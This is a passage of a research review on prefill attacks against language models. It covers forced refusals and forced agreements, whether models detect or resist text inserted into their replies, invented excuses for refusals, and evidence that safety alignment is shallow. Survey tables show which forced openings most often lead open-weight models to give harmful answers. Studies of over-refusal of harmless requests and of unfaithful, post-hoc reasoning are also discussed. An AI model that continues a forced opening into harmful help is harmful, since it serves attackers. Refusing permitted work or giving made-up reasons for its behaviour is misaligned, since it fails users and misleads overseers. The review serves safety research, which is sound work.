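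The closest recent evidence comes from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which one model continued a chain of thought that another had begun. On the safe XSTest requests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason gave helpful replies 97.2% of the time on its own. When it continued reasoning begun by Qwen3-4B, a smaller and more cautious model, the rate fell to 88.0%.

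The 9-point drop is not comparable to Olmo's 84-point rise in refusals. Qwen3-4B itself gave helpful replies to 84.0% of these requests, so only a minority of the prefills taken from its reasoning were likely to push toward refusal. If the larger model had adopted Qwen3-4B's decision every time, its score would have fallen by about 13 points, so it took on roughly 70% of the smaller model's extra caution. The influence was equally strong in the other direction, as Qwen3-4B's score rose from 84.0% to 93.2% when it continued the larger model's reasoning.

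Peng and colleagues then trained models to escape. They fine-tuned a model on safety examples until it refused too much, and used its reasoning to prefill responses to harmless requests. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained earned a high reward only if it abandoned this reasoning and answered. The training also included harmful requests prefilled with unsafe reasoning, where the model had to abandon the reasoning and refuse.

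An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91.9% for helpful replies to safe XSTest requests after this training, compared with 78.0% after standard reinforcement learning on the same data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 96.8% with either method. The training therefore led to less over-refusal in ordinary use for the Llama model, but the tests used no prefills, so they don't measure how well either model escapes a forced refusal.

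*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kinds of prefills but also rewards the quality of the reasoning. This should discourage a model from giving a suitable answer that its reasoning does not support.

### Are the invented reasons confabulation?

In neuropsychology, confabulation occurs when patients with certain brain lesions give plausible but false explanations of their own behavior and sincerely believe them, according to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026). Healthy people do something similar when they explain a preference with reasons that had no part in it. The paper suggests that language models may show a "structural analog", producing plausible explanations unconnected to the real cause.

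A forced refusal is an unusually clear case because we know what caused it. Someone typed the opening words for the model. If the model then writes that it cannot open the attached file, but the user attached no file, its stated reason is false and did not cause the refusal to begin.

But a model would produce the same sentence if it were only continuing text. Apologies in its training data usually come with reasons, so it is likely to write one next, and there are few true reasons to refuse a harmless request. This would not be confabulation, just as a novelist is not confabulating when completing a character's excuse. Ordinary continuation is the simpler explanation because it does not require the model to have any belief about its own behavior.

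Models also fit reasons to conclusions when no one has forced the start of their response. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes changed their arguments between two versions of a question so that they could answer "No" to both. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes pushing models toward wrong answers by changing their internal activations. The reasoning that followed sometimes relied on false premises, sometimes did not support the answer, and often did both. These results make it less surprising that a model would invent reasons for a forced refusal, but they don't settle what to call those reasons.

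The first question is whether the reason existed before the model wrote it. A test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) could be adapted to answer this. Researchers showed a model ten options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options, which suggests that the model had never made one. When they placed a choice in the model's context beforehand, that option received about 99.9% of the probability. The models also explained choices they had only just made, but when the researchers had supplied a reason in advance, the models gave that reason.

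A researcher could make a model begin its reply to one harmless request with the same apology many times. If the reasons it then gave varied widely, from a missing file to a lack of internet access, the model was probably making them up as it wrote. As a control, the researcher could state a real limitation in the prompt, such as having no internet access, and make a request that the limitation rules out. A model that can report a real reason should then give that one consistently.

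Scattered reasons would fit both confabulation and ordinary continuation, so a second test would have to attribute the refusal to someone else. The researcher could present the same unfinished apology as another assistant's line in a story and ask the model to complete it. If the model invented the same excuses equally often for the other assistant, ordinary continuation would be enough to explain them. If it gave different reasons for itself, and defended them when the user pointed out that they were false, the comparison with confabulating patients would be stronger.

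A third test, modeled on the "chicken" experiment, would change the training data. Researchers could replace one common excuse with another in the refusals a model learns from, retrain the model, and force it to begin with the same apology. If the excuses come from ordinary continuation, they should change to match the new data, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

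## Do models notice that an opening was not their own?

Some recent models can tell, when a researcher asks, that someone else wrote part of their reply, but they rarely mention it unprompted. They often abandon a forced opening without identifying it as someone else's, so an escape is not evidence that a model noticed anything. These studies forced preferences, ordinary answers and harmful answers, but not plain refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about forced refusals.

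### Separating detection from resistance

Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to recognize inserted text "prefill awareness." They measured the share of insertions that a model identifies when asked (detection) and the model's return toward baseline behavior (resistance).

Harmful text is poorly suited to testing this, because a model that breaks off from an opening about seizing power may have noticed that the text was not its own, or it may be refusing to continue harmful content. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Only eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

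The researchers inserted text in one of three places. In the first condition, they began the model's reasoning with a passage that leaned toward one option and stopped mid-sentence. They could not access Claude's real reasoning, so they used a visible block marked as thinking. In the second, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer. In the third, they invented a complete answer in an earlier turn and had the user ask for one final choice.

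The inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. A judge model then decided whether the reply had moved away from the inserted position. Finally, the researchers asked the tested model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.5

The table gives percentages of trials in which the inserted text argued against Opus 4.5's usual choice.

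| Place of insertion | Detected | Resisted | Resisted without detecting | Detected but did not resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 49 | 25 | 11 |
| Start of the answer | 35 | about 19 | 12 | 28 |
| Earlier turn | 9 | about 33 | 28 | 4 |

The two approximate figures follow from the other columns. The figure for the start of the answer is uncertain because, in a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues list only 74 resisting replies there, or about 11%.

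Opus 4.5 missed most insertions, but it never answered "not me" when all the text was its own (a false positive rate of 0%), so its detections were not lucky guesses. Across all eight models, the three places and both directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. How often a model detects insertions therefore barely helps predict how often it resists them.

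The clearest case is text inserted at the start of the answer, where in 28% of trials Opus 4.5 went along with a preference it did not hold and then correctly reported that someone had inserted text. The follow-up question may prompt a check that the model does not make while writing. With the most effective version of the question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

A warning before the reply also raised resistance, by 17 to 45 percentage points depending on the place. But in the earlier-turn condition, it raised the share of untampered trials that counted as resistance from 1% to 12%.

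Unprompted reports were much rarer. In a separate test, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement without being asked. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also described the ability as shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous.

A high rate of "not me" answers can mislead without a false positive rate for comparison. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, but the researchers had no examples of similar bad behavior by Opus 4.5 itself to compare them with. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

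Anthropic reports a few minor regressions in the newer Claude Sonnet 5's susceptibility to prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6. These regressions concern how the model responds to a prefill, which is a poor guide to whether it detects one, as the weak correlation shows.

### Four ways of turning back

Wang and colleagues read a sample of the 596 replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted, defined four patterns, and had another Claude model label all the replies. One reply could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

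| Way of turning back | All replies | Reasoning | Start of the answer | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering | 62.6 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 46.7 |
| Silent drift | 40.3 | 34.9 | 25.7 | 53.3 |
| Explicit correction | 26.7 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 21.9 |
| Abrupt stop | 4.9 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

In silent drift, the model writes its usual answer and never acknowledges the inserted one. For instance, when the answer inserted in an earlier turn was upbeat pop as background music, Opus 4.5 chose lo-fi beats and gave its reasons.

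When a model reconsiders, it changes direction with a soft phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". In one case, the inserted opening was praise for color-coded folders that stopped mid-sentence. The model finished the sentence in two words, then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels".

In an abrupt stop, the model breaks off with a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". In an explicit correction, it refers to the earlier position and rejects it. For example, after an inserted answer in favor of open-plan offices, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained that its "first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially", which still treats the inserted answer as its own.

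Where the text ends affects which pattern appears. A model that continues from the middle of a sentence needs a way to reverse the argument, so it usually reconsiders. In a new turn, it can start fresh, and silent drift becomes the most common pattern. A forced refusal that stops at "but I cannot" is more like the first case.

The labels are approximate. The judge's instructions ruled out combining silent drift with any other label, but silent drift and reconsidering add up to 102.9%, so the judge must have given some replies both labels.

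### Why style affects detection and preference affects resistance

To separate the effect of wording from that of the model's preference, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument. For Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 4.7, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rewording had almost no effect on resistance once the analysis allowed for differences between questions.

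Part of the effect on resistance comes from how the researchers defined it, because a model has little reason to move away from inserted text that supports its usual choice. Two further tests avoid this problem. In the first, which compared only texts that opposed the usual choice, resistance rose with the consistency of the model's preference, while detection stayed flat. In the second, the writer of the text had five of Opus 4.5's own replies to imitate. Detection then fell from about 35% to 6% in the reasoning and to zero in the other two places, while resistance fell less.

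A likely explanation is that the two measures depend on different information. The detection question is about authorship, and unfamiliar phrasing is evidence of another author whichever option the text supports. An unusual preference is weaker evidence, since a model could have argued for either option. A model can turn back without identifying who wrote the text, because the user's question is still in its context and makes its usual answer likely, especially when the preference is strong.

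This pattern did not hold for every model. Whether Gemini 3 Flash detected an insertion depended on the preference, not on rewording. Some models that seemed unable to detect insertions did detect them when the style was extreme. Gemma 3 27B flagged 96% of texts in cutesy internet speech, but only 1% of texts in all capitals.

Some of Opus 4.5's success also came from the test format. In 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, the model cited an odd structure, usually the visible thinking block, which it rarely writes for casual questions.

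### What applies to forced refusals

These prefills stated preferences, so the percentages should not be applied to refusals, which are probably harder to abandon. A stock apology also gives fewer stylistic clues that the model didn't write it, because it is shorter than a 25-word opening and common in many models' own replies. But for a model that normally declines conversationally, the stock phrase might itself be a clue.

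The distinction between detecting an opening and resisting it applies to forced refusals because it does not depend on what the opening says. A model could answer a harmless question after a forced apology without noticing that the apology was not its own, or it could complete the refusal and, when asked, report that the apology was inserted.

Preference probably matters here too. A forced refusal of a harmless request goes against what the model would normally do, while a forced refusal of a harmful request usually agrees with it. The preference results therefore predict that models will escape more often when the request is harmless, as Olmo did. They also suggest that rewording an apology in the model's own style would make it harder to detect but not much harder to escape, which would be easy to test.

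Wang and colleagues came closer to refusal with 331 questions about moral judgments and about statements such as a desire for more power. On these questions, stronger values raised Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning from 49% to 87%. But its balanced detection accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and untouched text, fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. When the model resisted, it almost never disowned the inserted text, and instead objected to the question or called the text its own mistake.

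### Models are less certain after text they did not write

Foreign text can also change a model's predictions when the model makes no comment on it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this change with entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy, measured in nats, is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 2.3 when ten are.

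Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then processed all the answers as if it had written them. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Among models with around 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text than on other models' text. G. and Lindsey summarize the effect as entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. The effect nearly disappeared in models with about 2 billion parameters.

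The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap, so the effect comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training extended it to text outside that turn.

Part of the explanation is surprise, which is −ln of the probability the model had given a token just before reading it. Entropy tends to rise after unexpectedly surprising tokens and fall after unexpectedly predictable ones. G. and Lindsey found an approximately linear relationship:

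ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

S is the surprise of the latest token, H is the entropy before it, and ΔH is the change in entropy after it. The slope a was similar in chat and on web text, but β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. Entropy therefore falls in a conversation even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations to represent more surprise, entropy rose, which indicates that surprise is a cause of changes in entropy.

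A prefill can raise entropy even if its wording is the model's own. When asked to "think of a food", Llama largely settles on a topic before writing its first token. The researchers took "Haggis is" from Llama's reply to a request to describe haggis and used it as the prefill for the open request. Entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas tested, while the base model showed the reverse.

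A forced refusal of a harmless request also departs from what the model was about to write, so it should raise entropy similarly. Higher entropy would make unlikely continuations, including an escape, more probable. G. and Lindsey did not test refusals or count escapes, so this is a prediction.

### Explicit reports use a different mechanism

G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B does not use the rise in entropy as its signal when it reports a prefill. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether this had happened.

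A model stores intermediate results as it processes a user's message and uses them to write later tokens. The researchers let Llama continue from "Haggis is" after the open request about food. Before the verdict, they replaced the stored results for that request with those for the request to describe haggis. The reply stayed the same, but it now matched what the model had apparently intended to write.

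Across five subject areas, the swap lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four. A swap in the opposite direction made the model report a prefill when there had been none, and this worked in all eight areas at some point in the reply.

Because the swap worked even after the reply was complete, the model must compare its earlier plan with the finished text when it prepares the verdict. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the internal representations of entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the remaining part reproduced the full effect.

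Llama can therefore become less certain after a foreign opening without being able to use that uncertainty to report the opening. This could help explain why detection and resistance are so weakly related, although Wang and colleagues tested different models and did not examine their internal activations.

### Do models disown harmful replies they were forced to begin?

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models by forcing them to agree to harmful requests. After a model finished its reply, they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They counted an answer as a claim if the model said it had meant the reply.

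The wording comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that altered models' activations and examined what the models reported. Researchers forced Claude models to begin a reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread", and the models then called the word an accident. When the researchers also added a representation of bread to the activations from before the reply, the models accepted the word as intended. As in the haggis experiment, changing what the models appeared to have planned changed what they reported.

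On requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe, the ten models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. They claimed only about 48% of the replies they had written without a prefill, so not claiming a reply does not mean that a model recognized it as foreign. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the two rates, which they call the recognition gap. The table shows the claim rates for six of the models, in percent.

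| Model | Replies without a prefill | Prefilled replies | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8 | 12.7 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 8.9 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0 | 50.4 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 28.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9 | 77.1 | −9.2 |

Even this gap may have little to do with authorship. Most of the replies without a prefill were refusals and most of the prefilled ones were harmful answers, so a model could produce a large gap just by rejecting harmful text.

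A control with harmless prefills unrelated to the request supports this explanation for two Qwen models. With these prefills, Qwen3-14B claimed 84.1% of its replies, compared with 83.9% without a prefill. Gemma 3 27B claimed 14.2%, compared with 48.5% without one. Gemma may have detected the insertion, but "accident" is also a reasonable description of a reply that starts on the wrong subject.

Qwen3-14B disowned most harmful prefilled replies when asked whether it had meant them, but when asked whether anyone had tampered with its response, it said no 99.9% of the time. The models' reasons for disowning a reply sound plausible, like their invented excuses for forced refusals, but they seldom included the true one, that someone else had written the opening. Llama models mostly cited their policies, Qwen models said they had not intended the content, and Gemma models cited a failure of their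 safety systems. None of the eight categories of reasons covered prefilling, and only 0.4% of the answers fell outside those categories.

Nguyen and colleagues then suppressed refusal in six of the models by removing the refusal direction. The recognition gap fell to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six. Over the full set of 1,085 requests, Llama 3.1 8B's claim rate for prefilled replies rose from 28.6% to 60.6%, the same as its new rate for replies without a prefill. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

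The result suggests that these models disown a harmful reply largely because they would refuse the request. The control experiment makes this less certain, because removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four models, and in Qwen3-14B it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The two interventions differed most clearly in Gemma 3 27B, where the gap fell from 13.1 points to 2.4 after removing the refusal direction but rose to 17.6 on average after removing a random one.

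A further check included a prefill that began with a refusal and then turned toward answering. In four of five models, it produced a smaller recognition gap than a plain forced agreement did. The refusal may have made the whole reply look more like something the model would write. This is not a test of a forced refusal, because the prefill already included the turn toward answering.

Training models to answer the question about intent correctly widened the gap in all six trained models with at least 8 billion parameters. But it did not improve their answers about tampering, and it made most models more likely to continue a harmful prefill. In Gemma 3 27B, one form of training raised the attack success rate under forced agreement from 39.6% to 68.2%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening replies with a separate safety filter instead of relying on a model to report on its own replies.

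## What happens when the forced opening agrees instead of refusing?

Most models continue forced agreements as well as forced refusals, even when agreeing means giving a harmful answer. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B usually gave the harmful answer. Some newer models resist forced agreement better, but few models recover once a harmful answer is well under way.

Many researchers explain this by saying that refusal depends only on the first few tokens of a response. The forced answers alone do not show that, because a language model with no safety training would also continue from an opening that agrees.

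### The origin of the shallow alignment account

The term comes from the 2024 work of Qi and colleagues, who measured how much safety training had changed a model's predictions at each position in a reply. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

P(v) is the probability the aligned model gives token v, Q(v) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the aligned model shifts probability toward tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

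For example, suppose a reply can start only with "I" or "Here". If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.0 nats. If there are again two possible tokens later in the reply, and the aligned model gives one of them 70% and the base model gives it 60%, the divergence is only about 0.02 nats.

Qi and colleagues compared how aligned models and their base versions predict the same harmful text. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At every position in each answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then compared their predictions for the next token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed much more in the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the aligned models predicted much the same text as the base models.

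The researchers then forced aligned Llama 2 to begin its replies with the first tokens of these answers. The share of its replies that GPT-4 judged harmful rose from near zero to 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, and even after 40, 43% of the replies were not judged harmful.

Fine-tuning results are similar. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where it had been least likely to produce the harmful text.

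The chain rule shows how a model in this state can pass ordinary safety tests. In the extreme case, the model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but, given that token, would write the rest with a probability of 1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model never gives the answer unless someone else supplies the first token.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. People who write example replies do not naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once those replies always begin with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would write after a harmful start.

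### A survey of 50 open models

The largest study of forced agreement so far is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests. They sent each request 115 times with a forced opening, using five versions of each of 23 kinds, and 115 times without one for comparison.

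Two judge models scored the replies, and an attempt counted as a success only if both found that the reply gave strong, usable help. The judges saw the request and the continuation but not the forced opening, so a sentence from the prefill could not bias their verdicts, as described earlier. Studies of forced refusals could also hide the opening from their judges.

The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The last column shows the most effective kind of opening for each model, with five attempts per request. For models that reason before answering, the opening was at the start of the reasoning unless marked otherwise.

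| Model | No forced opening, 115 attempts | All forced openings, 115 attempts | Most effective kind, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83.2 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9 | 100 | 91.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67.0 | 97.2 | 91.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.0 | 96.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3 | 97.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 75.4 | 32.4 |
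| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the answer | 29.6 | 100 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the reasoning | 0.6 | 25.1 | 17.3 |

The middle column measures how often a persistent attacker could succeed over many attempts, so it is a poor measure of how reliably a single opening leads the model to comply. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 115 would succeed 99.7% of the time. The last column is a better measure, although it still counts the best of five attempts with an opening chosen for its success.

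Model families differed most without a forced opening. DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama models gave many harmful answers if asked often enough, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next rarely did. Forced openings removed most of this difference. The main exceptions were Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS with the opening in its reasoning. Openings tailored to these two models raised their rates of harmful answers to 54.8% and 92.2%, respectively.

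Larger models were generally no more resistant to forced openings. In the eight Llama 3 chat models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, forced openings produced harmful answers to 96.6% to 98.3% of requests. Without them, the rate was 88.8% for the smallest model and 67.0% for the largest, so forced openings eliminated the largest model's advantage. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the rate under forced openings rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

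Some of Qwen3-Next Thinking's resistance may come from the scoring. With the most effective opening for each judge, one judge found harmful answers to 87.7% of requests and the other to 97.2%. Counting only replies that both judges marked harmful reduced the figure to 32.4%. The model clearly resisted more than most, but how much more depends on how strictly one defines a harmful answer.

The effect also depends on what the opening commits the model to. Across six large models, a short, general agreement led to harmful answers for an average of 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% for an agreement that named the subject and 73.7% for the most effective kind of opening. Similarly, base models were less likely to keep refusing after "I apologize" than after "I apologize, but I cannot". Most of the six models could also reason after the opening, which gave them a chance to reconsider.

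*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures forced agreement by the increase it causes:

P(comply | request, opening) − P(comply | request)

For the 115-attempt rates above, the increase is 16 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 25 for GPT-OSS with the opening in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 would look more resistant by this measure, even though it answered nearly every harmful request. The difference isolates the effect of the opening, but a small difference may only mean that the model rarely refused without the opening.

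### How often models recover unaided

An attack success rate does not show how often a model recovers, because failed attacks include vague, repetitive and off-topic replies as well as refusals. So the 43% of Llama 2 replies that were not harmful after 40 forced tokens are not all recoveries. The same applies to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that five models gave harmful answers an average of 49.6% of the time after 5 to 25 forced tokens.

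In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, forced the beginnings of these answers on other models, and counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. After 25 forced tokens, refusal rates on one set of requests fell from about 100% to below 10%, including for recent models such as GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rates were between 0% and 1.3% on four sets of requests.

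Some models recover more often when the forced opening is shorter. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced several open models to begin with a brief agreement. Four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters then refused 0% to 5% of harmful requests, but Phi-3-medium-14B still refused 15% and Qwen2.5-7B 24%. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the larger Phi model refused less often than the smaller Qwen model.

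Both studies identified refusals by matching phrases, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and a 50-token window also misses later refusals. Struppek and colleagues found that several reasoning models often wrote the harmful material in their chain of thought and then refused in the final answer. They counted these replies as harmful because the material was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The model recovers in its final answer, but anyone who can read the reasoning already has the material.

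### Does this mean refusal is only a few tokens deep?

The KL measurement has weaknesses, but it is the strongest evidence for shallow alignment because it compares aligned models with their base versions. A high attack success rate shows only that a model continued the text.

The divergence between base and aligned models also falls with position when safety is not the main subject. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found this when they compared the models on the aligned models' own answers to 1,000 varied instructions. In Llama 2, 77.7% of the tokens that the aligned model chose were also the base model's first choice. Many of the other tokens set the style of a reply, such as "Thank" or "However", though they also included words of apology and refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise finds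 that most of what alignment changes is in the first positions, and that these changes are largely in style.

An early peak is therefore a general result of turning a base model into an assistant. The low divergence later in a harmful answer is more relevant to safety, because a model with deeper alignment should tend to stop there.

A base model is also an imperfect comparison because it lacks all the assistant's training, including the parts unrelated to safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. Both its aligned and unaligned versions differed from the base model from the first token to the last, because the base model started answering immediately. The divergence between the two trained versions, however, peaked around the decision and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a model can be trained so that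 its divergence from its base stays high throughout replies to safety requests, so the early peak is not inevitable.

An aligned model may also be fairly likely to break off a harmful answer even when its divergence from the base model is low. Suppose the aligned model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token, the base model has a 0.01% chance, and the two otherwise agree. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per token, yet the aligned model would break off within 50 tokens about 40% of the time. The tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the real chance is usually much lower, since a recovery rate below 10% over 50 tokens corresponds to less than about 0.2% per token.

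### Continuation as a rival explanation

Any language model tends to continue the text it is given, so an aligned model might follow a forced agreement even if its safety training had changed the whole reply. The training would still make refusal more likely at every token, but the forced text would have a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.5 usually went along with an answer someone else had begun even in the earlier tests of harmless preferences, where safety was not at stake.

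In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that continuation also makes alignment shallow. They measured how much probability two Llama base models gave to each next token in refusals and harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first positions. A base model given the start of a refusal can therefore predict much of the rest.

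This affects training because a model learns less from a token it already gives a high probability. In standard fine-tuning, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That factor is 0.99 if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, and 0.05 if it gives a later word 95%. Training on complete refusals can therefore mainly change how the model begins them.

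Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this result by assuming that later tokens become almost certain. But the probabilities they measured level off around 0.5, where the push from training is still about half its maximum. Continuation can therefore explain why training concentrates on the opening, but not why it would leave the later tokens untouched. Qi and colleagues' explanation, that training contains almost no examples of recovery, may explain that.

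Lyu and colleagues also question whether depth is the right way to describe the problem. They found that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal redirected two chat models in more than 75% of tests. Newer text can therefore override a refusal that has already run for many tokens, so forcing a model to begin refusing doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

### Which comparison would separate the explanations?

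The survey by Struppek and colleagues allows a rough comparison because it includes base and chat versions of the same models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers with the most effective kind of opening, and with five attempts and no opening. For the Qwen3 chat models, the researchers skipped the reasoning stage and placed the opening after it.

| Model | Base, no opening | Base, forced opening | Chat, no opening | Chat, forced opening |
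|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.6 | 89.9 | 23.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.5 | 93.3 | 7.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.5 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 53.6 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 86.6 |

The chat models gave far fewer harmful answers than the base models when no opening was forced, but nearly the same number when one was. As shallow alignment predicts, safety training seems to have added little resistance beyond the opening.

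However, these figures come from the most effective openings and the best of five attempts, so most are close to 90% and would hardly show resistance that could stop a weaker opening. Base models may also give fewer harmful answers without an opening because they are worse at answering questions. If so, the forced text helps them start answering and also steers them toward harm.

Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models whose parameters had been edited to remove refusal. With five attempts per request, the edited models gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, similar to the unedited models under all the forced openings. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of edited and forced answers on clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the edited model's answer better in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but rated the forced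 answer better in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the Qwen models' safety training may still have affected what they wrote after the opening, or the inserted text may have led to worse answers.

A better control would use two chat models with identical training, except that one had never learned to refuse. Researchers would give both models the same harmful requests, once each, force each reply to begin with the same short, weak agreement, and count how often each model went on to refuse. If the rates were equal, the safety training would have had no measurable effect after the opening, as the shallow account predicts. If the safety-trained model refused more often, its training would still have an effect after the opening, even if the forced text usually outweighed it. Kwon's comparison of small chat models with their base versions suggests that ordinary continuation explains most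 of the behavior and that safety training makes refusal slightly more likely.

The same two models should also be tested on openings that are harmless but unlike anything they would normally write. If they continued these as readily as a harmful agreement, they would have a general tendency to follow the opening they are given, and continuing a harmful agreement would be little evidence of how deeply they had learned to refuse.

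## Does reasoning before the answer change the outcome?

Reasoning can change whether a model refuses, but mainly on borderline requests, and in some models the first sentence of the reasoning largely determines whether the model refuses. Letting a model reason after a forced opening sometimes helps it abandon that opening. Researchers have mostly tested this with harmful requests and openings that lean toward complying, and only a few results involve anything like a forced refusal.

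### Two places to force an opening

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then the answer. Anyone who controls the output can force the opening of either part. The chain rule splits the chance of a refusal in the same way:

P(refuse | request) = Σ P(reasoning | request) × P(refuse | request, reasoning)

The sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. The first factor covers what the model writes while reasoning, and the second covers how it answers after that reasoning. If the forced opening is in the answer, the model can abandon it only in the rest of the answer, but if it is in the reasoning, the model may still write hundreds of words before it answers.

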